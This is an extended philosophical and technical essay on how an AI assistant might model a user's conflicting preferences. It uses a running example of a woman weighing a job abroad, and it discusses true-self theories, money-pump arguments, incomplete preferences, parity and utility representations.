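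In *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014), Sebo argues that a person can rationally hold two best judgements at once, one of which takes more into account than the other, and that it can be rational to act on the narrower one. Watson similarly accepted that a person's standpoint may contain conflicts that nothing can resolve, although he suspected that someone split badly enough between two standpoints does not really have either.

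### The self that knows everything

Huck's judgement is poor partly because he has been taught falsehoods, and Ana may be wrong about what life abroad would be like. One remedy is to ask what a person would want with full information. In two 1986 papers, the philosopher Peter Railton developed this idea into a theory of what is good for a person. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk because it would remind him of home. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. An idealised Lonnie, who knew everything about his body and circumstances and reasoned without error, would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

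Railton asks what the idealised person would want for the actual one, not for himself. A version of Lonnie who knew every street in the city would have no use for a map, but he would want the real Lonnie to carry one. The idealised Lonnie starts with Lonnie's own desires and temperament, so what counts as good for Lonnie should be something he could come to find attractive, not a standard imposed from outside.

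The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a related idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as a goal for a future AI far more capable than people. In his example, a man called Fred must choose between two boxes and wants the one with a diamond in it. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this should give him box B, because he wants the diamond. Yudkowsky extends this reasoning from Fred's ignorance to all the ways people fall short of their own standards. The AI should act on what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

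Yudkowsky meant his proposal to apply to humanity as a whole, but he described three ways extrapolating even one person's wishes can go wrong. The result may vary unpredictably with small differences in how the AI works it out (he called this spread). The person's wishes may still contradict each other after extrapolation (muddle). Or the result may be so far from what she now thinks that nobody could easily explain it to her (distance). He wanted the AI to act only where the extrapolated wishes agree, and thought stopping an action should require less agreement than going ahead with it. So his proposal does not assume that extrapolation will produce a single set of wishes.

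David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that the fully informed person could exist. To compare two lives fairly, they argued, you would have to know what living each one is like, not just read a description of it. But some experiences depend on not having had others. In Sobel's example, part of living in an Amish community is knowing little about other ways to live. Someone who arrived there with vivid memories of many other lives would not find out what that life is like for the people in it.

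One could have the idealised person live each life in turn, forgetting the previous ones, and restore all the memories at the end. Sobel replied that we have no reason to trust the person's judgement once the memories are restored. Their view of one life might depend on which life they remembered first, and there may be several equally good ways of restoring the memories that lead to different verdicts. Knowing so much more, they might also see little value in any life the ordinary person could have, just as many people think they would rather die than live with severe brain damage.

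Rosati objects that how a life feels depends on the character of the person living it. If the idealised Ana keeps her present temperament while she tries out a life of writing in the country, she may learn only how a restless lawyer would find it. If she takes on the temperament of someone who thrives there, she can appreciate that life from the inside, but she is no longer much like Ana. The actual Ana can then reasonably ask why she should take such a different person's advice.

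A defender can give up the demand for full information. Lonnie needs to know one fact about milk, not what every possible life would be like, and most mistakes that an assistant could correct are similar. If Ana believes that the post abroad covers school fees, and it does not, the assistant should tell her. This seems right, and it makes the informed self a sensible guide wherever more information would lead nearly everyone to the same correction. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson (2013) considered a more ambitious reply, in which an AI would simulate several idealised versions of one person, developed along different paths, and let them vote and bargain. No single mind would then have to take in every possible life, but the proposal gives up the single authoritative self, because several versions of the person decide together.

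### The consistent chooser left when errors are removed

Economists came to a similar idea by a more practical route. Once psychologists had shown that people's choices shift with how options are presented, economists could no longer assume that a choice reveals what is best for the chooser. Many treated the inconsistency as error. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler argued in 2003 that people sometimes make choices they would not make if they had complete information, unlimited powers of reasoning and complete self-control. Their best-known example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food comes first. Since the manager has to put something first, they suggest choosing the food that customers would pick if they made no such errors. This reasoning, which aims to make people better off by their own standards, is the core of behavioural welfare economics.

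This approach is attractive for a personal assistant, which could collect the user's choices, remove the effects of haste, tiredness and the order in which options appeared on the screen, and keep the stable preferences underneath. But such preferences may not exist. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) objected that the approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists who "purify" preferences assume that removing the shell would reveal the inner agent's consistent preferences, but they offer no psychological theory of how that agent works or why it should be consistent.

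Infante and colleagues imagine a customer called Joe, who takes cake when the cake is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is. They then imagine someone with Joe's tastes but unlimited attention, knowledge and self-control. This person's choice might still depend on the display. Seeing the cake close up can make him feel like having it, and he makes no mistake of logic or fact if he acts on that feeling. He can work out what follows from his desires, but he can't use reasoning to discover a fixed ranking of cake and fruit that he never had.

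Daniel Hausman replied in the same year that economists can correct preferences without believing in an inner rational agent. If a customer takes the cake because she misread the label and thinks it contains no nuts, that mistake is enough to make her choice a poor guide to what is good for her. On this view, purified preferences are useful because they are better evidence of a person's welfare than raw choices.

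Hausman is right about the nuts, and an assistant that refused to correct such mistakes would not be much use. But the defence covers only inconsistencies traceable to a recognisable mistake. Ana can prefer the post abroad when asked at lunchtime and her family when asked on Sunday without holding a false belief or reasoning badly. A developer can still remove one of these preferences, but he can't call this correcting an error without showing what the error was.

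Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone can't reveal what a person wants. In his research agenda *Synthesising a human's preferences into a utility function* (2019), Armstrong accepts that people's preferences are contradictory, incomplete and easy to manipulate, and that there is no true utility function to discover. He therefore proposes to construct one from partial preferences, which a person forms by imagining two situations that differ in some respect and judging one of them better. Ana does this when she pictures the school run and thinks, "I'd hate to miss that." A system could also ask brief hypothetical questions, provided that asking them doesn't change the person much.

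The system would then put the partial preferences on comparable scales, give each a weight and add them up. In a simple form, the score of an option $x$ is

$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(x)$$

where $u_i$ is one partial preference and $w_i$ is its weight. Preferences about preferences can change the weights. If Ana wishes that she cared less about status, the system would give her desire for status less influence, which is a place for Frankfurt's second-order desires inside a calculation. Armstrong does not expect a uniquely correct answer. He is looking for a result that is adequate, which a person could live with and which avoids disasters.

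This is worth attempting because an AI that acts for someone will settle her conflicts one way or another, and a method with explicit weights is easier to examine than one that settles them by accident. But the result depends heavily on the weights. If we treat the three columns of Ana's table as comparable and weight them equally, part-time work wins with 18 points, against 17 for her present job and 17 for the post abroad with paid trips home. If we double the weight of her career, the post abroad with trips home wins with 27. If we double the weight of her family instead, she keeps her present job with 26. Each result is consistent, and would look equally authoritative to an assistant that saw only the final scores. Armstrong acknowledges that somebody has to choose how to combine her priorities, so his programme is a proposal for constructing an authoritative self and can't also be evidence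 that Ana already had one.

### Where people locate someone else's true self

All of these arguments rely on judgements about examples. Most readers feel that the unwilling addict is really the man who wants to stop, and that Huck is really the boy who protects Jim. Psychologists have studied how people make such judgements and found some reason to distrust them.

In *Value Judgments and the True Self*, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked people about the "true self" of others, meaning who they are deep down. In the first study, participants read about people who had changed morally, for better or worse, and judged how far the new behaviour reflected the person's true self. They were more likely to say it did when the change was good. According to *The True Self* (Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, 2017), participants attributed a man's change to his true self when he became a loving father,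 but to his "surface self" when he became a neglectful one.

This might simply mean that people think well of human nature, so Newman and colleagues also tested whether the answer depends on the observer's own values. In one case, a Christian man believed that homosexuality is a sin but was attracted to other men. Liberals tended to see the attraction as part of his true self and conservatives did not, although both groups were judging the same man. Participants did not consistently favour either feelings or beliefs. According to Strohminger and colleagues, whether people assign the feeling or the belief to the true self depends on which they think is good.

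Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two studies. PCI RR (2025), a peer-review service for studies planned in advance, confirmed that they collected no data until reviewers had accepted the plan, which makes it hard to adjust an analysis to suit the results. The first study's main effect held up but was smaller. When participants had to choose one of the given answers, whether the change was good or bad explained 20% of the relevant variation in their choices, compared with 39% in Newman and colleagues' original study. The replication's *Reply to decision letter #372*, written to its reviewers, gives average true-self ratings of 68.4 for good changes and 54.9 for bad ones, from about 800 people. The difference is clear, but individual ratings typically lay 20 to 25 points from the average, so many participants must have been quite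 willing to see a bad change as reflecting someone's true self.

People generally judge themselves more favorably than they judge others, but Strohminger and colleagues report that people see both their own true selves and other people's as good. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* found this belief even among misanthropes, and in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, where people tend to define themselves through their relationships. When told that someone's true self was bad, participants accepted it, but less firmly than they assume a true self is good when told nothing.

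The effect extends beyond talk about true selves. In five experiments described in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (2014), the belief in a good true self affected what participants thought another person valued, and whether they thought that person was happy or had shown weakness of will. A developer or a model has to make these same judgments when deciding which of a user's signals to treat as noise.

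They also suggest a different reading of the philosophers' examples. Readers treat the unwilling addict's reflective judgement as authoritative and the impulse as foreign, but do the reverse with Huck. No theory that always favours reflection, or always favours feeling, fits both reactions. A simpler explanation is that readers disapprove of addiction and approve of freeing Jim, and identify the real person with the side they approve of.

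### What a bias in judging implies for a designer

Suppose the team building Ana's assistant has to label her signals as "really Ana" or "noise". A team member who admires ambition may label her lunchtime job search "really Ana", while one who thinks parents should be at home may choose her Sunday regret. Both would feel that they were observing something about her rather than applying their own values. A language model asked what she "really" wants may make the same kind of judgement, because it learned from text written by people who do, and its answer would be harder to recognise as anyone's opinion.

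A team can check whether its labels follow the labellers' values by asking people with different values to label the same signals separately. It can also reverse the content of the signals while keeping their form. For example, if Ana spent her lunch hours reading about part-time work and felt on Sundays that she was wasting her talent, the team could ask whether it would still call the lunch hours procrastination. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective set of preferences as the user's own, which is easy to accept when the impulse is to watch one more video, but harder when the impulse is to phone a lonely father during working hours and the considered plan is to be more productive.

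The experiments don't show that there is no true self. People could be biased in locating something that exists, just as parents overestimate their children's talents even though children do differ in talent. Strohminger and colleagues are sceptical because people's idea of the true self depends so heavily on the observer and because nobody can check it against anything observable, but that is a further argument, which the experiments don't establish. The arguments for the philosophical theories also survive in part. Watson's point that nobody can reject all of her values at once and Railton's point that some of our wishes rest on false beliefs don't depend on reactions to a story. The experiments do weaken the step from "this seems to be who she really is" to "this is what the assistant should act on".

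A designer also can't ignore the idea of a true self entirely, because it matters to users. Strohminger and colleagues describe a person who wants to make a lot of money and to create a beautiful work of art. If she regards only the second desire as part of her true self, satisfying it will make her life feel more meaningful in a way that earning the money will not. Ana may well think of her novel this way. Research also links beliefs about the true self to how satisfied people are with their decisions.

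Ana's opinion about which self is real has a different standing from a developer's, even if the same bias produces both. A developer who places the real Ana in whatever he thinks good is telling us about his values, while Ana is telling us about her own, and Watson thought that a person's values gave one side of a conflict its authority. Her answer can still be wrong in the ways that Watson and Arpaly describe. She may be repeating what her family approves of, or may care about something she has not noticed. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* found that people's true-self judgements correlated only weakly with what they took to be socially approved, with most correlations between 0.07 and 0.30. An assistant that hears Ana call the novel "the real me" learns that she values writing it, but not that she would give up the post abroad for it or has stopped wanting the post.

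## Whether a rational person must have consistent preferences

Ana wants both the post abroad and the time to write her novel, and calling one of these wishes her real self doesn't make the other go away. Many economists and decision theorists would say that the problem lies with Ana, because rational preferences are consistent. In their view, a user model that made her preferences consistent might help her. Their main argument is that a clever trader can take money from anyone with inconsistent preferences and give nothing in return. This argument works much better against some kinds of inconsistency than others.

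### Cyclic preferences and the money pump

Suppose, as before, that Ana prefers the post abroad to her present job, her present job to part-time work, and part-time work to the post abroad. She could arrive at this circle without being confused, by preferring whichever option in each pair most of her priorities favour. In her table of scores, two of her three priorities favour the option she prefers in each pair.

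A recruiter who controls all three contracts now makes her some offers. She starts with the post abroad.

1. For $20 she can exchange the post abroad for part-time work, which she prefers, so she pays.
2. For $20 she can exchange part-time work for her present job, which she prefers, so she pays.
3. For $20 she can exchange her present job for the post abroad, which she prefers, so she pays.

Ana is back where she started but has lost $60, and the recruiter can begin again. Gustafsson (2022) tells the same story about a dean and a newly hired professor in *Money-Pump Arguments*. The scheme assumes that Ana would pay at least a little for each exchange, which seems reasonable if she really prefers what she is getting.

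The obvious reply is that Ana would see this coming. Suppose she knows that the recruiter will make only these three offers and that only the last exchange costs money. She can then reason backwards from the last offer. If she held her present job at that point, she would pay $20 to go abroad. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her abroad and $20 poorer, which she likes less than part-time work, so she should refuse it. She makes the first exchange, keeps the part-time work and pays nothing.

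Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats the standard money pump, but he describes another that works on people who plan ahead. Ana again starts with the post abroad, and the recruiter makes each offer only if she has refused the one before:

1. She can pay $20 to keep the post abroad and hear no more offers.
2. She can exchange the post abroad for her present job, free of charge.
3. She can exchange the post abroad for part-time work, free of charge.

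If the third offer came, Ana would accept it, because she prefers part-time work to the post abroad. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to part-time work, so she would accept the second, because she prefers her present job. This means that refusing the first offer would leave her in her present job. She would rather pay $20 and go abroad, so she accepts the first offer. Yet she could have gone abroad for nothing by refusing all three. Gustafsson extends the scheme so that the victim pays over a million dollars, provided that adding the same small sum to every option never changes her ranking.

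No recruiter is likely to try this. Gustafsson replies that whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet, so preferences that would serve her badly in even one possible situation are irrational in every situation. Someone who sees rationality as a set of habits for getting by in the actual world can reject that premise, and would worry about cyclic preferences only where people actually make repeated offers.

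### Preferences with gaps

Rational preferences are also supposed to be complete, so that for any two options, Ana either prefers one or values them equally. Gustafsson thinks this is less demanding than it sounds, because Ana only needs a way to compare the options when the question comes up. She doesn't need to have ranked every possible job in advance, just as a calculator doesn't need to store the answer to every sum.

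Suppose Ana has no such way of comparing a job abroad with her present one. She prefers one option to another only if it is better for at least one of her priorities and worse for none. She prefers A+, the post abroad with paid trips home, to A, the same post without them. But she has no preference between either of these and B, her present job. The recruiter makes two offers.

| Offer | Why Ana may accept | What she then has |
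|---|---|---|
| Exchange A+ for B | She does not prefer A+ to B | B |
| Exchange B for A | She does not prefer B to A | A |

Ana has lost the trips home and gained nothing, although her preferences contain no cycle.

This money pump is weaker, because her preferences never require her to accept the offers. Gustafsson concedes that it is a poor way to exploit anyone, since she might stop at B and the recruiter would gain nothing. She can also protect herself. If she knows that both offers are coming, she should keep A+, because giving it up can't lead to anything she prefers and may lead to something worse.

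But another scheme turns this caution against her. Ana holds A+, and the recruiter again makes each offer only if she has refused the one before:

1. She can pay $20 to keep A+ and hear no more offers.
2. She can pay $40 for the same thing.
3. She can exchange A+ for B, free of charge.
4. She can exchange A+ for B and pay $20.

Small sums don't help her choose between the two jobs, so she might accept or refuse the fourth offer. Refusing the third offer therefore risks getting B at a cost of $20 when she could have had it for nothing, and can't lead to anything she prefers to B. If she is cautious, she would accept the third offer. Her choice at the second offer is therefore between A+ at a cost of $40 and B, and she might choose either. So refusing the first offer risks paying $40 instead of $20, again with no prospect of anything she prefers. She therefore pays the $20, although she could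 have kept A+ for free.

In his 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley suggested a simple solution, which is never to choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. In the two-offer scheme, Ana holds B and refuses A because she remembers giving up A+, which is better. The rule also protects her from the four offers. She will not pay $40 after refusing to pay $20 to keep A+, or pay $20 for B after refusing it for free. She can safely refuse the first offer, because nothing she might choose later is worse than accepting it.

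The drawback of this rule is that it makes her choices depend on their history. Two women with the same preferences could both have the present job and both be offered the post abroad without trips home. The one who used to hold A+ must refuse, while the one who never had it may accept. Gustafsson would object that A+ is a sunk cost and that only the options still open should guide a choice. His argument for completeness depends on this principle.

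Ignoring the past is a good principle when considering it would lead someone to choose what she now likes less, as when people sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. But Ana has no preference between the two jobs, so by her own standards she loses nothing by basing her decision on past choices. This does require her assistant to keep a record of the offers she turned down as well as the job she has.

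### Whether gaps would close by themselves

Even if gaps are safe, a sensible person might do better without them. Several essays by AI alignment researchers discuss this possibility. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a person with gaps as a committee whose members each have a consistent ranking and must all agree to any change. If Ana's three priorities formed such a committee, she would stay in whichever job she had, because moving from A+ to B would be worse for her career and her novel, and moving from B to A+ would be worse for her family. An indifferent person would switch jobs whenever switching was free.

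Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, and that the number of members is finite if the number of options is. He also suspects that this description is literally true of people. If an AI could read preferences from a complete brain scan, he would bet on it finding several separate optimisers negotiating with each other. The mathematics doesn't support this bet, because it shows only that a person with gaps in their preferences chooses as such a committee would. Someone with one undivided mind who lacked an answer to some questions would choose the same way.

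A committee in which each priority has a veto can reject a step that would lead to a better outcome. Suppose Ana has A, and moving to B would, a month later, bring an offer of A+, which is A plus trips home. She rejects B because of her career and her novel, so she never gets the trips home, even though they conflict with none of her priorities.

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, therefore disagree with the earlier essay. They argue that the members would do better to make a deal before any offers arrive. Their example is two friends choosing a pizza, but the same kind of deal would work for Ana. The members representing her career and her novel would promise not to block a move from A to B, and in return the member representing her family would promise not to block a move from B to A+. If one kind of offer is likely to be more common, the members can draw lots to decide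 whether each promise takes effect, with the odds set so that she ends up in B as often as before. The only overall change is that she has A+ more often and A less often.

With both promises in force, however, Ana ranks A+ above B and B above A, so the gap is gone. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that anyone with gaps of this kind has an incentive to close them. They present the argument as a sketch and list several problems with it. The argument requires the members to have similar expectations about which offers will come. It also assumes that the members plan ahead when they make the deal but not when they respond to offers, which is an odd combination.

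Thornley's reply focuses on that combination. If Ana can see that B leads to A+, she can accept B as a step on the way and needs no deal. If she can't see it, missing A+ is like failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won, and gives her no reason to change her preferences. A deal helps mainly when someone with foresight sets the preferences of someone who will act without foresight. A developer may be in that position when building an assistant that handles each message as it arrives, but people can often look ahead for themselves.

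*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) supports Thornley's side with proofs. Its rule resembles Thornley's but applies to whole plans. At each point the person takes the plans she now finds acceptable, rules out any that was worse than another of them at an earlier point, and follows any of the rest. Petersen proves that someone whose preferences have gaps but no cycles, and who follows this rule, never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when she is uncertain about what will happen.

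Each choice under such a rule limits the next, which raises the worry that the rule slowly fills the gaps in a person's ranking. Petersen responds with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it has not come to prefer hay. Petersen proves that, for people who don't know in advance what choices they will face, the rule closes no gaps if no new options appear. If new options do appear, there is a permanent limit on how much of the ranking the rule can fill in.

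Thornley and Petersen have the stronger argument about rationality, since a person who plans ahead can keep the gaps in her preferences without losing by them. But when she has to choose between options she can't compare, an assistant can easily mistake her choice for a preference, as an observer might with the mule. It may also misjudge her competence, since forced choices can look inconsistent. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that such choices will make her look less than fully rational to a system learning from her. According to earlier work that the paper builds on, an assistant has less incentive to leave a decision to a person if it is too sure of what she wants and believes she is irrational. Forced choices could therefore make an assistant less likely to consult Ana on the questions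 that divide her most.

### Why cycles are harder to defend

A defender of cyclic preferences can make a similar reply to the money pump. Ana could resolve at the start to keep the post abroad and refuse every offer, and the recruiter would get nothing. But she would then have to refuse part-time work even though she still prefers it to the post abroad. A person with gaps in her preferences doesn't have to act against any preference, because she only uses her past choices to decide between options she can't rank.

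Cycles cause trouble even when nobody is trying to exploit them. If Ana's preferences have gaps but no cycles, any finite set of jobs includes at least one that she doesn't rank below any other. Her assistant can offer her that job, or several such jobs, as reasonable choices. With the cycle, she always prefers another job to whichever one she takes.

Bradley (2015) similarly argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rationality requires neither completeness nor transitivity, only a weaker condition named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. If Ana regards each option in a chain as at least as good as the next, she must not strictly prefer the last to the first. Her gaps satisfy this condition, but her cycle violates it. Bradley shows that his proposed choice rule always leaves her at least one permissible option if and only if her preferences meet the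 condition.

Some apparent cycles disappear when the options are described fully. In an example that Gustafsson discusses, a man prefers staying at home to a trip to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but would go mountaineering rather than stay at home. The cycle disappears because "staying at home" is really two options. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him a coward, but staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. Gustafsson allows this kind of redescription only where a rational person may care about the difference. Otherwise anyone could explain away any cycle by declaring every choice unique.

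Ana can remove the cycle from her preferences without giving up any of her priorities, each of which ranks the three jobs consistently. The cycle arose because she treated a two-to-one majority among her priorities as a preference. If she stops doing that, her preferences have gaps again, because she has no preference between any two of the jobs.

### Whether a hard choice is only an uncertain one

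Gaps in preferences may be safe and still be a sign of ignorance. Perhaps one job is better for Ana and she hasn't worked out which. The standard example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother during the German occupation of France. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, asks us to suppose that the student knew exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be without him. Even then, the choice would seem just as hard.

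The options don't seem equal either, for the same reason as the legal and musical careers in Raz's example. Philosophers call this reasoning the small-improvement test. Call joining $F$ and staying $M$, and let $F^+$ be joining with a slightly better chance of being useful. Write $\succ$ for "is preferred to" and $\sim$ for "is exactly equal in value to". The test relies on this inference:

$$F^+ \succ F \ \text{ and } \ F \sim M \quad\Rightarrow\quad F^+ \succ M$$

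The student prefers $F^+$ to $F$ but still doesn't prefer $F^+$ to $M$, so if his preferences are transitive, $F$ and $M$ were not equal. An assistant could test Ana the same way by asking whether another $500 a year would settle her choice between going abroad and staying. If it would, she was close to indifferent. If even $5,000 makes no difference, the assistant should not record the two jobs as a tie.

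Some philosophers accept all this and still think a hard choice is only an uncertain one. Someone looking at two distant mountains of about the same height may not know which is higher. If a friend builds a one-metre cairn on top of one of them, the viewer still doesn't know, although there is a right answer. The student might likewise know every consequence of his choice but be unsure how much each matters.

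The comparison has a weakness, because someone who had to bet on the higher mountain would now bet on the one with the cairn, whereas the student doesn't feel that a slightly more useful posting makes joining the better bet. A defender of the uncertainty view would have to add that the student's estimates are too rough for such a small difference to register. That may be true, and the small-improvement test can't rule it out. Wang reports that most philosophers working on the subject reject the uncertainty view, but doesn't argue against it.

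Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues instead that such options are "on a par". Options on a par must be comparable, and Chang uses a chain of small steps to show that these are. Mozart was clearly a greater artist than a very bad painter, so the two can be compared. Chang then imagines a slightly better painter, then one slightly better again, and so on up to Michelangelo. No small step seems enough to make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. But neither seems the greater artist, and the small-improvement test suggests that they aren't equal, so Chang concludes that they are on a par.

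The argument resembles an ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, although removing enough grains clearly does. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable with" may be vague in the same way as "heap". If so, a long series of small steps can lead from comparable to incomparable without any one step making the difference. Chang anticipated that vagueness might be a problem, but Elson argues that her defence addresses only one of two ways it could undermine the argument.

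Ana can lack a preference whichever side of this dispute is right. If her options are on a par or incomparable, there may be no preference to discover. If she is merely uncertain, she may have good reason not to form one yet. Thinking can help her in both cases. On the uncertainty view, she is trying to find an answer that already exists. Wang agrees with Chang that deliberating can also lead people to prefer one option when there is nothing further to find out.

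How much someone should deliberate depends on what is at stake. Wang has no preference between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture, and thinks picking at random would be entirely reasonable. But it seems wrong for the student to toss a coin over whether to leave his mother in wartime, even if neither option is better. Ana's decision is more like the student's than Wang's.

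### Wholeheartedness and ambivalence

Gaps in a person's preferences can be bad for them even when they cost no money. In a lecture in the early 1990s, Frankfurt compared ambivalence to a disease of the will and described a healthy will as unified, or wholehearted. On his view, someone who endorses two conflicting desires partly defeats himself whichever one he acts on, because he frustrates the other. A wholehearted person may still have to fight a craving for the rest of his life, as the unwilling addict does, provided he is clear about which desire he wants to act on.

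Other philosophers defend ambivalence. Amélie Rorty (2014) argued that some ambivalence is appropriate and responsible, including the kind that arises in close relationships. Logi Gunnarsson (2014) and D. Justin Coates (2017) also denied that a divided will is always a defect. If two goods really conflict, being drawn to both can be an accurate response.

Suppose Sartre's student joins the Free French and, to become wholehearted, disowns his wish to look after his mother. His will is now unified, but she needs him as much as before. If he had stayed ambivalent, he would still look for ways to help her, perhaps by sending money or taking his leave at home. Ana's ambivalence could be useful in the same way. If she goes abroad still wanting to be with her family, she has a reason to ask for the paid trips home and to think hard before extending the contract.

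Frankfurt could reply that the student doesn't need to be ambivalent to do any of this. He could be fully resolved to fight and still grieve for what he left behind, and act on that grief where he can. This is often the best outcome, and it explains how someone can live with a hard decision after making it. But Frankfurt asks people to be clear about which desire should win, and Ana may have no basis for that clarity before she decides. If she made herself wholehearted about the post abroad then, she would be more certain than her reasons justify.

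Ambivalence can also be miserable or paralysing. Ana may lie awake over the decision every night, or put it off until the recruiter's deadline passes and she has kept her present job by default. She then has a good reason to want to be less divided, and to ask for help. That reason comes from the harm of staying divided, so it doesn't show that either wish was mistaken or require her to disown the one she doesn't act on. Taking the post for a year and setting a date to review it might be enough to let her sleep.

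## Ways to represent conflicting priorities in one model

If Ana takes the post abroad for a year but still wants to be at home, her assistant needs a user model that can record both facts. Designers can choose among several formats, from a single number for each option to a written account of her reasons. If the format cannot express a conflict, the model will omit it no matter how much data the assistant collects.

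### One score with noise

The simplest format gives each option one score and treats any departure from the scores as random error. When there are only two options, the noisy-choice formula with $\beta$ becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta\,[V(x)-V(y)]\right)}$$

Here $V(x)$ is the score of option $x$, and $\beta$ again measures how reliably the person chooses the higher score. Only the difference between the scores matters. A large difference in favour of $x$ brings the probability close to 1, and a difference of zero makes it one half.

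This format needs only one number per option, can predict a choice between two options the person has never compared, and tolerates an occasional mistaken choice. But it gives the same prediction for a person who is torn and a person who doesn't care. In Ana's table, the post abroad with paid trips home (A+) and her present job (B) each total 17 across the three columns, so the model predicts that she will choose each half the time. It makes the same prediction about whether she wants her work phone in black or grey, which hardly matters to her. Her assistant could safely pick the phone for her, but if it picked the job just as casually, she might lose seven points on the family scale and gain four on the career scale and three for the novel.

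Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the formula also keeps the relative odds of two options the same whatever else is on offer. This doesn't fit a guest who would happily stay for tea but hurries home when the host also offers cocaine. To represent that guest, an engineer would have to give "tea with this host" a new score once the host offers cocaine.

### A score for each context

Some of these failures disappear if the model keeps separate scores for separate situations. The user who likes quiet restaurants with clients and noisy ones with friends gets two scores for each restaurant, and the man who drinks coffee in the morning and tea in the afternoon gets two for each drink. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a more compact version, the conditional preference network. It stores statements such as "with clients, quiet over noisy, other things being equal", and it can leave two options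 unranked if no statement covers them.

Dividing a user's choices by context quickly leaves little data for each context. Five yes-or-no facts about a situation, such as whether it is a weekday or whether the user is at work, produce 32 possible contexts. A log of 320 choices then contains an average of ten per context, and none for some contexts.

Ana's main difficulty, though, is that her decision affects more than one context. A model might accurately record that at lunchtime she prefers the post abroad and on Sundays she prefers her family, but whichever job she takes will affect both her lunch hours and her Sundays. Separate scores describe preferences that vary by context well, but they don't help when all of those preferences bear on one choice.

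### Adding up separate priorities

A weighted sum, the form Armstrong proposed, preserves the conflict because it keeps a separate score for every option under each priority. Engineers use weighted sums when a machine has to pursue several goals. Wang describes a self-driving car that chooses its path by combining terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use into a single total. Engineers set the weights by trying them in test scenarios because the car has to steer, and nobody claims that the weights express a defensible moral judgement about who should bear which risks.

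The sum requires an exchange rate between priorities, and applying one removes the conflict from the result. A+ and B tie, just as two identical options would. Flanigan and Si assume that each priority judges a case without regard to other cases, and that the person's answers are noisy but never undecided. They prove that a weighted sum of any number of priorities then predicts exactly the same answers as some single score in a Bradley-Terry model, and vice versa. A record of forced choices therefore can't show whether the separate priorities exist. Evidence for them has to come from somewhere else, such as what Ana tells her assistant.

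Wang calls the underlying difficulty the Identification Problem. An optimiser chooses the option with the highest value of some function. Either two numbers are equal or one is higher, so an optimiser can only rank A+ as better than B, worse than B or equal to it. It cannot represent the options as incommensurable.

An engineer might avoid the exchange rate by keeping the columns separate and removing only the dominated options. An option is dominated if another is at least as good on every priority and better on at least one. Researchers have used this method, called Pareto optimisation, to compare hundreds of possible rules for distributing donated livers, leaving policymakers to choose among the remaining rules. For Ana, it removes the post abroad without trips home (A) and keeps A+, B and C.

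That is useful, but the surviving list is the same whether she finds the three jobs equal, incommensurable or easy to rank. In Wang's example, a shopper compares three apples and four oranges with one apple and seven oranges. Neither bundle dominates the other. One shopper might find them exactly equal in value and another might be unable to compare them, but the method would treat both shoppers identically. It would also keep both options in a choice nobody would find hard, such as preventing the Holocaust or eating a piece of cake, because the cake does better on one of the two objectives.

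A system may spread its probabilities evenly over the options because they are incommensurable, because they are equal, or because it lacks information, so checking how even the spread is does not show which explanation is right.

It is less clear how far this applies to today's assistants, because most of them run on language models. Wang accepts that a language model asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona predicts text rather than literally maximising a function of architecture and prices. It can write that the choice is hard, but he doubts that such statements would be reliable, since the data behind them rarely distinguish incommensurable options from equal or uncertain ones, and few people could label the difference consistently. His worry is reasonable, but he offers no test of it. His argument is strongest against assistants that reduce what they know about a user to one score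 before they act.

### Several rankings that must agree

A model can represent gaps in a person's preferences by storing a set of utility functions and ranking two options only when all of them agree. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004) show that this format is very general. They consider someone who compares gambles and meets the standard conditions of expected utility theory except that some gambles may be unranked. There is always a set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions that reproduces this person's preferences:

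$$x \succsim y \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \mathbb{E}[u(x)] \ge \mathbb{E}[u(y)] \ \text{ for every } u \text{ in } \mathcal{U}$$

The symbol $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as", and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average utility over a gamble's possible outcomes. If the outcome is certain, this average is its utility. The set works like the committee of subagents in which every member has a veto.

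If Ana's three columns are the members, the model ranks A+ above A and leaves every other pair of jobs unranked. It also passes the small-improvement test, which a weighted sum fails.

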